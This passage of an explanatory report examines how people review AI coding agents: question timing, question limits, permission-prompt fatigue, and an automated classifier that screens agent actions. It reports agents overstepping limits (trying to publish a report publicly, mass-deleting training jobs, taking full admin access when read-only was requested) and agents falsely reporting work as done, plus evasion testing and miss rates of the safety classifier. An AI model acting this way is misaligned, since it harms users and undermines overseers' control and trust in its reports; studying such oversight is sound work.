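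The timing of an interruption also matters. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that a boundary most viewers agreed on would be a good time to interrupt, and the middle of a step a bad one. Another 16 people then corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched the web, and occasionally had to choose a headline for a news story when a full-screen window appeared.

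People rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the program interrupted them at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones. They also rated it 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took, so completion times would again have missed most of the burden. Ratings were also better at the best moments than at random ones, but with so few participants, only the difference in time pressure was statistically clear.

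A convenient time for the user to answer a question may be too late for the agent. Gulati and colleagues found that, in tool use, an answer about the goal lost most of its value once the agent was 30% of the way through its steps. If the user won't reach a natural break for another 20 minutes, an agent that waits may do a lot of work based on a wrong guess. It would be better for the agent to ask about the goal before the user turns to something else, and save smaller questions for the next break.

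### How people respond to an assistant's questions

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, gave people a product description to read and then took it away. A shopping system tried to find the product by asking these people questions, which they could answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The system corrected any wrong answers before using them for 53 people, and used the answers as given for 48 others.

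| | System corrected the answers | System used the answers as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Wrong answers | 17% | 12% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

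People typically answered a question in about five seconds, and nearly all of them called the questions easy. Yet they were often wrong about a description they had read moments earlier, even though the researchers had excluded anyone who seemed to answer at random. Zou and colleagues think these mistakes confused the system, which then had to ask more questions. In the group whose answers were corrected, about half said they would be willing to answer six to ten questions. Participants were paid and had been assigned a product, so they may have persisted longer than ordinary shoppers would.

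"Not sure" made up about a tenth of the answers and gave the system no information, yet it took the longest, an average of 10.8 seconds compared with 6.6 for a correct answer. The difference can be much larger at work, where a user who lacks the expertise to answer can spend an hour looking it up or ask a colleague, which means the agent has interrupted two people. She can also guess, and whoever uses the result may have to deal with any mistakes.

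*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports a test in which 33 people with programming experience worked with a coding agent trained to ask questions. They thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases, and they often criticised two comparison models for asking too few. Some complained that the trained agent's questions were generic, or that it kept asking for details they didn't have. People evidently don't mind being asked questions, but an agent needs to move on when they don't know the answer.

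The agent can also take over some of the work of answering. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a coding assistant that can suggest possible answers with its questions. In one example, a programmer gave it an unfinished function for fetching a user's data. It asked which data to return, such as a name or email address, and what to do if the request failed. The programmer answered only the first question, and the assistant chose a sensible way to handle failures on its own. Student raters preferred its questions to an untrained model's for precision in 68% of comparisons. But they were judging prepared conversations, so their ratings don't show which questions were easier to answer.

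Letting people skip a question also reduces the burden on them. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes that someone searching the web can ignore a clarifying question and go straight to the results, which may not be possible with a speech-only system. An agent that stops until it gets an answer is more like the speech-only system, because the user can't skip the question and still get a result.

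Answering questions can also make people less careful about checking the result. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of the three decisions, the recommendation broke a requirement in the written brief. The brief for the lock, for instance, required installation within a week, while a question might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves.

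People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted the recommendations unchanged, even when they contained mistakes. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, perhaps because they assumed the assistant had got that part right after discussing it with them.

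Some of this may be reasonable, because the recommendations that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better. But the planted mistakes broke explicit requirements, and 143 of the 180 participants had said they always or often checked details themselves when working with AI. This is a serious hidden drawback for anyone who relies on both questions and review to catch an agent's errors, because the questions may prevent some errors but make others easier to miss.

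### Limits on how often an agent may ask

A user who finds questions burdensome could limit their number. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such limits, which they call interruption budgets, using language models in place of people. One model played the customer and another scored how much attention each question would take. The burden scores that follow are therefore a model's ratings, not measurements of anyone's time or fatigue.

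The scoring model rates a question's readability $r$ from 0 to 20 and its value $v$ from 0 to 10. To have a high value, a question must ask for something that the user hasn't already said, the agent can't look up, the task requires and the user can supply. The cost of the question is

$$1 + \left(1 - \frac{r}{20}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{v}{10}\right)$$

Every question therefore imposes a burden of 1 to 3 units. One with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 imposes 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Suppose an agent asks a customer who has placed only one order to confirm which order she means. That question is easy to read but pointless, so it might score 18 for readability and 1 for value. Its burden would be 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units, more than that of the first question, which is harder to read but more useful.

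Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, handled 382 customer service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. The table gives averages, with the task score out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost in units | Task score | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 49% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 80% |
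| No limit | 4.4 | 49.4 | 100% |

Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Zhang and colleagues point out that the task score makes the limits look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned most of it. A limit of one question removed about half of the improvement gained by asking questions.

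Going from three questions to no limit adds 2.8 points for 1.6 more units of the user's attention, or about 1.8 points per unit. A limit of three is better for users who would give up more than that to save a unit of attention, and no limit is better for those who would give up less. The choice also depends on the model. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

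An agent could get around a limit on messages by putting several questions in one message. Agents did this somewhat more often when they could send only one message, but the number of individual questions still fell by 68%. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the burden on users by only 16%.

The limits didn't cover the identity checks and confirmations that company policy required, which averaged more than three per conversation. Customers still have to deal with these, and if each one counts as a unit, the savings shrink to between 17% and 38%.

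A limit also doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues therefore had agents check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said and what the agent had found during the session. The check could approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. With the same limits, the check cut the attention cost by another 13% and lowered the task score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Agents that checked their questions without the record did worse than agents that didn't check them and had the same attention cost.

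Even with the record, the check often wrongly treated the options on an online shopping page as the shopper's preferences, although a list of available waist sizes doesn't show which size she wears. Shopping agents already learned too little, finding out only 31% of what the shoppers wanted even with no limit.

Two professional annotators read 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of each pair, and judged which was more tiring. Leaving out ties, they picked the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their choice 74% of the time, and the readability score alone 57%, which could be chance. This fits the idea that pointless questions are the tiring ones, although the questions in each pair differed little in readability. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations rather than interrupting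 their own work to answer questions.

### Fuller instructions, stated assumptions and drafts

A user who writes fuller instructions chooses when to do it, so nobody interrupts her. But she has to think of everything herself, including cases that may never come up. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe the aim as keeping the following total as low as possible:

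$$\alpha C + \beta A$$

Here $C$ is the effort of specifying the task, $A$ is how far the system's choices differ from those the user would have made, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. Another paragraph of instructions is worth writing only if it prevents enough wrong choices to justify the effort.

One study compared several ways of specifying a task, giving each of its 388 participants five minutes. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences, while others answered questions from GPT-4. The system then predicted their decisions, such as which articles they would want to read. Its predictions were often better after questions than after a written paragraph, and people reported that answering took no more effort than writing, and often less. However, the participants had nothing else to do at the time, so the result supports a short interview before the work begins more than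 it supports questions spread out during it.

Once the work is under way, an agent can often state an assumption and carry on. It might write, "Totals are in euros, as in last year's report." Let $s$ be the time the user takes to read this, $p$ the chance that the assumption is wrong, and $k$ the time it takes to correct if she notices. If she misses it, which happens with probability $m$, a wrong assumption costs her $L$. The expected cost is

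$$s + p\,[\,(1-m)k + mL\,]$$

Suppose reading the note takes half a minute, the assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, correcting it takes three minutes, and fixing a report that went out in the wrong currency takes an hour. If the user always notices a wrong assumption, she spends 1.4 minutes on average, much less than the five minutes she would spend on a question. If she misses one wrong assumption in four, the average rises to 5.7 minutes, and the agent should have asked. Asking and assuming take her the same time when she misses about one in five.

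Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent also compared asking with being corrected, but people don't always notice what needs correcting. In a pilot for Zheng and colleagues' experiment, only six of 21 people spotted a recommendation that broke a stated requirement. A clear assumption at the top of a message would be much easier to spot, though probably not if it were one of 30. An agent should therefore state the few assumptions that would change the result most.

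A draft works better than a question for choices that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as the tone of a letter. The user can read one page in two minutes and say it sounds too formal, whereas a question about tone may leave her and the agent with different ideas of "friendly". Checking a 40-page draft takes much longer, so the agent might write one section and get her reaction before going on.

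### Questions that help people decide

Users may be glad to be asked about something they have no preference on yet, even though forming one takes effort. Li and colleagues' participants reported that interactive questioning brought up things they hadn't thought of. One of the tasks was to specify what counts as a valid email address, and few people have a view on how many subdomains an address may contain until someone asks. A person who writes the instructions alone can leave out such a point without realizing there was a choice.

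There are hints of the same thing in web search. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) looked at a panel that offers possible answers to a clarifying question. In 7.3% of interactions with the panel, people clicked more than one answer, which suggests they were exploring. They may also have clicked again because the first answer led to poor results.

An agent's question can also narrow the options a user considers. If the agent asks whether the totals should be in euros or dollars, the user may not think of showing both. When she hasn't yet formed a preference, an open question or a few contrasting examples would restrict her less, although she would need longer to respond.

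Zhang and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure how questions help people decide what they want. Their simulated shoppers had fixed lists of requirements and were instructed to state no preference about anything else. A question could bring out a requirement on the list, but it couldn't lead a shopper to a new idea. A limit of one question may suit someone returning a pair of shoes, but it is probably too strict for someone who has asked an agent to help plan a wedding and doesn't yet know what kind she wants.

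## Deployed agents: what usage records, surveys and incidents show about repeated review

Most people in the experiments on user burden used an assistant briefly, on a task someone else had chosen. Programmers now use coding agents on their own work every day, and the companies that sell the agents record that use. The best records come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex. Both companies earn more when people trust agents with more work, so readers should be more cautious about how they interpret the records than about the counts they report.

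### Four ways to review an agent's work

A person can review an agent's work at several points, and the timing affects which gaps she is likely to find. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out the inactive customers" from a database without saying what "inactive" means.

| Form of review | What she sees | What happens with the inactive customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command at a time, before it runs | She has to work out from a delete command which customers it covers | Many requests, each hard to judge by itself |
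| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | She reads "no orders for one year" and changes it to three | The plan may not cover what the agent finds later |
| Watching and interrupting | The work as it happens | She sees too many deletions and stops the agent | She has to be looking, and some customers are already gone |
| Correcting finished work | The result | She finds good customers missing and has the agent restore them | It works only if somebody kept a copy |

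*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes similar differences as roles for the user. A *consultant* contributes expertise and preferences while the agent does most of the planning and the work. An *approver* steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The framework lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver, and there is now a good deal of evidence about it.

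### Why people stop reading permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

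An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine. Prompts that take five seconds each could even save time overall if the user rejects the right 3% of commands and each rejection prevents a loss of more than about three minutes.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

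Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the owner of a real database might check more carefully. Anthropic was also promoting a product that replaces the prompts. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were the same throughout. Earlier research on computer warnings also found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

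Plans probably get more scrutiny because users still think of the decisions in them as their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Permission prompts concern execution, which users have mostly handed over, so users often have formal but not real authority over the commands. Some of the difference in rejection rates may arise simply because a first plan is more likely to need changes than a routine command.

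Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In Anthropic's data for June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. By an overlapping measure, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

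Standing permissions are acceptable in themselves, but many of the rules users wrote were very broad. For example, a rule that lets an agent run any Python program lets it do anything such a program can do, including delete files. A user who wrote that rule to avoid interruptions during testing probably gave the agent much more authority than she intended.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people using Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically more often as they gain experience. Among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran this way. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

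Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions behind them. The study defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving every action.

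The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same study, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience but is still low. A typical session has about four turns, so if interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a session would rise from about 19% to about 31%.

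Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from users turning off approval prompts. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. With the prompts off, she can object while the agent works only by interrupting it, so interruptions could increase even if she objected no more often than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave, and Anthropic notes that those who stay may be attempting harder tasks.

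Watching an agent is easy when it works for a short time, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch an agent for that long, and they are likely to come back at the end and look at the result.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Review therefore appears to be less common on harder work, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

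### What the agent asks about, and what users have to tell it

The same study has some of the only large-scale evidence on questions from a deployed agent. Claude sorted 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common causes.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
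| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, which is the kind of stop that benchmarks mostly test. Claude stopped far more often to offer a choice of approaches. In those cases the user may have had no preference until she saw the options, and so could not have included one in her instructions. Requests for access and approval, which together made up 23% of stops, required someone's permission and not just information.

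Some interruptions reveal gaps that the agent missed. In nearly a third of interruptions, the user supplied context or a correction that Claude had not asked for. Some of these corrected plain errors, so the figure isn't a count of unnoticed gaps. In 5% of interruptions, the user changed what she wanted halfway through, the closest thing in these records to renegotiation between firms. Claude could not have anticipated these changes, and a fuller first instruction would not have helped.

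Anthropic reports that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on the most complex tasks Claude asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Both results suggest that how often Claude asks depends partly on a task's difficulty. They don't show that Claude asked at the right moment, which mattered a great deal in the benchmark experiments, or that its questions were necessary. Anthropic makes the same point and adds that product features, such as a mode in which Claude drafts a plan first, may affect how often Claude stops. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, so the frequency of its questions partly reflects that training.

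Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff hadn't simply stopped paying attention. But the models and the product also improved during those months, so these figures don't show how much of the change was due to staff learning to give better instructions.

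### One person and many agents

Approving agents' actions and watching them work both become harder when one person runs several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex. The table covers one week in June 2026.

| | Individual users | Users in organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

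Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on a single day. The busiest 1% reached about 71 hours of agent work a day by running several agents in parallel. Someone who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it.

OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it unusually well, so they are a poor guide to ordinary offices today, though Johnston and colleagues present them as a possible preview. Outside the company, most people still run one agent at a time, but they are giving it larger jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated these durations from a small sample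 of users who agreed to share their data.

People seem to start with a broad request and settle the details afterwards. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. This resembles the way a firm places an order and then deals with problems by telephone. However, some later requests may be small because the main job is finished.

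A user's agents can also need answers at the same time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a Codex agent preparing a daily sales report has to ask which time zone sets the start and end of each business day, while a second agent working on an online checkout has to ask whether coupons and loyalty discounts can be combined. Both are sensible questions about details the user left out, but answering one takes her attention from the other. Wang and colleagues also mention an internal study at Anthropic by Wilmers and colleagues (2026), which describes employees juggling requests from their agents and building tools to sort them by priority. So at least some of the heaviest users of agents have found these requests burdensome.

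### What developers say they delegate, approve and check

Usage records show what people clicked but not why. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of them in the United States, who use coding agents. About half gave agents a lot of independence in testing and documentation, compared with 39% in security work and 34% in planning.

However, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave agents, while differences between activities accounted for only 2%. The clothing trade in Hadfield and Bozovic's interviews had a settled rule about when a manufacturer must query an order, but coding doesn't seem to have an equivalent for agents yet. An agent that learns from one developer when to stop and ask may annoy the next one, or give her too little chance to object.

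Developers most often intervened when the agent departed from what they had meant. Of those surveyed, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% had intervened over a risky command. When asked where an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Of the developers who had intervened over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others.

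Many developers checked the finished code much more carefully than the actions that produced it. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to review actions less carefully when agents asked for approval.

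Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. This doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would fix the problem.

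Developers who inspected a *diff*, a display of exactly which lines changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. A reviewer with a diff can judge specific changes instead of having to imagine the effects of a command shown on its own.

Reviewing an agent's work also takes effort, which people don't always count when they say the agent saves them work. In the survey, 83% said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code. Agents often reported a job as done to 41% of respondents when parts were missing or broken, so developers can't safely rely on an agent's report instead of reviewing its work.

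Respondents described their own habits, and the sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, many because people had filled in the questionnaire too fast to have read it. The remaining answers match Anthropic's records on the main point, that people often approve single actions after only a superficial review.

Developers keep some decisions to themselves. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed the writings of four well-known programmers who adopted agents early, in 2025. All four settled the purpose, the constraints and the test of success before they delegated anything. Agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but the programmers decided on the overall design. In a 2026 survey of developers, Ververs and colleagues found that agents had become much more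 involved, while people remained accountable for the result.

Those developers mostly thought of collaboration as dividing the work into steps for the person, the agent and both together. This is a way of assigning what Bolton called control rights. Ververs and colleagues expect the division to need regular revision as agents improve, and to cause friction in teams whose members divide the work differently.

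Some jobs, at the other extreme, are too small to need much agreement. Anthropic studied how its staff use Claude and found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances that people would usually have put off. If an agent misreads a request like that, the user loses little and can ask again.

### A program that decides what a person sees

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having software review most actions. In *auto mode*, which it made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, a separate program called a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier allows ordinary actions and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.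 In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

This is a form of escalation that can work even when the agent is confident and wrong. It also brings back written terms, because Anthropic's rules about secrets, public websites and unsaved work apply to every user who hasn't changed them, much as a court's default rules apply to parties whose contract doesn't cover an issue. Some rules hold even if the user asks for an exception. For instance, a user who wants to send confidential data to an outside site has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

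The classifier makes mistakes too. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval is a bad safeguard, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with actions designed to evade it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither test shows how often the classifier stops harmless work. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but an unknown share of the blocks may have been false alarms.

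Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

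The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers, because users chose their own settings. Someone who works on a live database may prefer to approve each action, and her sessions would contain more serious accidents whichever method worked better. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

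### Three near misses

Anthropic published short accounts of three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company.

In one incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, during a long session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. In the third, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

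| | Public report | Mass deletion | Excessive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the scope ambiguous? | Partly: the instruction may not have covered a failed upload | Unclear: Anthropic doesn't describe the instruction | No: the request was for read-only access |
| Did the agent notice a problem? | It noticed the failed upload, but apparently not the risk of publishing | Nothing suggests that it did | Nothing suggests that it did |
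| Could it have asked? | Yes, and the user decided what to do after the block | Probably, if someone was available | Yes, though it had no need to |
| When did review catch it? | Before publication | Before the commands ran | Before the role took effect |

Only the case of the report clearly resembles a gap in a business contract. The user wanted the report in a certain place, and the instruction apparently didn't cover what to do if that place was unavailable. Almost any employee would have known that a public website wasn't an acceptable substitute. Asking would have solved the problem, but Claude treated the failed upload as a technical obstacle rather than a reason to consult anyone.

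In the billing case, the instruction was complete and unambiguous on the point that mattered, so neither more detail nor a greater willingness to ask clarifying questions would have helped. A person or an automated check was needed to compare the action with the request.

Ordinary approval prompts might have caught all three, but the testers' record suggests that a user halfway through a long session would often have clicked "approve". A review of the finished work would have come too late for the report and possibly for the training jobs. The excessive access would have been easy to remove later if someone checked and nobody had already misused it.

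Anthropic chose these cases to demonstrate that the classifier works, so they can't show how often it fails or what happens when it does. They still illustrate how an agent can go wrong without any sign of doubt that would lead it to ask.

### Why some mistakes can wait and others can't

Later correction is attractive because it spares the user all the questions about things that went well. What it is worth depends on how much of the damage a correction can undo. Let $p$ be the chance of a mistake, $m$ the chance that the reviewer misses it, $L$ the loss if the mistake stands, and $k$ the loss that remains even after she corrects it, including the time it takes her. Before subtracting the time spent on reviewing, the expected benefit of later review is

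$$p\,(1-m)\,(L-k)$$

Suppose an agent updates a price list, with a 10% chance of a serious error that would take 300 minutes to deal with if nobody noticed it. The reviewer notices 80% of such errors. If the list is still a file on her computer, she can correct the error in ten minutes, and her review saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 290 ≈ 23 minutes. If the agent has already sent the list to customers, she may have to apologise and honour some of the wrong prices, so the error still takes 250 minutes to deal with. The same review then saves only four minutes. For an act that nobody can undo, $k$ equals $L$ and later review saves nothing, even if she notices every error.

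The remaining loss $k$ also tends to grow with time. In the benchmark experiments, an answer about a task's goal lost most of its value once the agent had built on a wrong guess. A reviewer who catches an error in the price list before the agent uses it for 50 quotations has one document to fix instead of 51.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of outside companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a typical Claude Code session, the user sends about four prompts, and each sets off about ten actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of 40 actions would have about a 27% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, these actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so some users would encounter them daily and others hardly ever.

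Whether an action is reversible often depends on facts that a permission prompt doesn't show. A command that resets a project to its last saved version destroys any work the user hasn't saved. Sending code to a shared folder leaks it if the folder is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether there is unsaved work and whether the folder is public before it decides. A person who sees only the text of the command would have to remember to check these things herself.

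Mistakes in software are easier to catch and undo because programmers keep old versions of their files, can run tests, and can usually review a change before customers see it. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample, so the low share of irreversible actions may not hold as agents spread to other kinds of work. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort or the same expertise as producing it.

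Even in software, someone who reviews only the finished product won't notice if the agent read a file of passwords or deleted data while writing good code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers kept or checked a log of agents' actions. When these developers described what would persuade them to give agents more independence, more than half of their answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

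These differences suggest that the form of review should depend on how much damage a later correction could undo. The user could wait until the end to review edits to files with saved versions, and ask to see the plan when the direction of the work is in doubt. She would individually approve only the few steps that she can't take back. She is more likely to read an agent's requests if it stops ten times a month instead of a hundred times a day.

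### Whether a correction lasts

A correction is more useful if the user has to make it only once. One developer in Wu and colleagues' survey complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". In the same survey, 38% of respondents chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

An agent can lose a user's corrections when a session ends. In the survey, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% had lost progress when an agent's working memory reset unexpectedly. Users would have had to repeat any correction that neither they nor the agent had written down.

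The most direct remedy is to turn the correction into a standing instruction. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users have used *skills*, which are reusable, shareable sets of instructions for a complex job. A user who has twice told an agent to leave cancelled orders out of the monthly report can add that instruction to the skill for monthly reports, and every agent that uses the skill will then receive it. The innovative firms in California did something similar when they solved a new problem and attached the answer to their written agreement.

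Users can make a permission permanent more easily than a correction. Clicking "don't ask again" allows a type of command from then on, but to make a correction last, a user usually has to work out how far it should apply and put it into words. Agents may therefore gather standing permissions faster than standing limits, unless users or their employers deliberately write the limits down.

Expertise also matters, because users can't correct mistakes they don't recognise. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated how well each user understood the task. When sessions ran into trouble, users rated as novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts achieved verifiable success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in 4%. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went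 well may have made its user look more expert. But the comparison adjusted for the type of task and its estimated value, and most of the improvement came between novices and people with a moderate grasp of the subject. A user who knows her field reasonably well may therefore be able to put a troubled session right without being an expert or knowing how to program.
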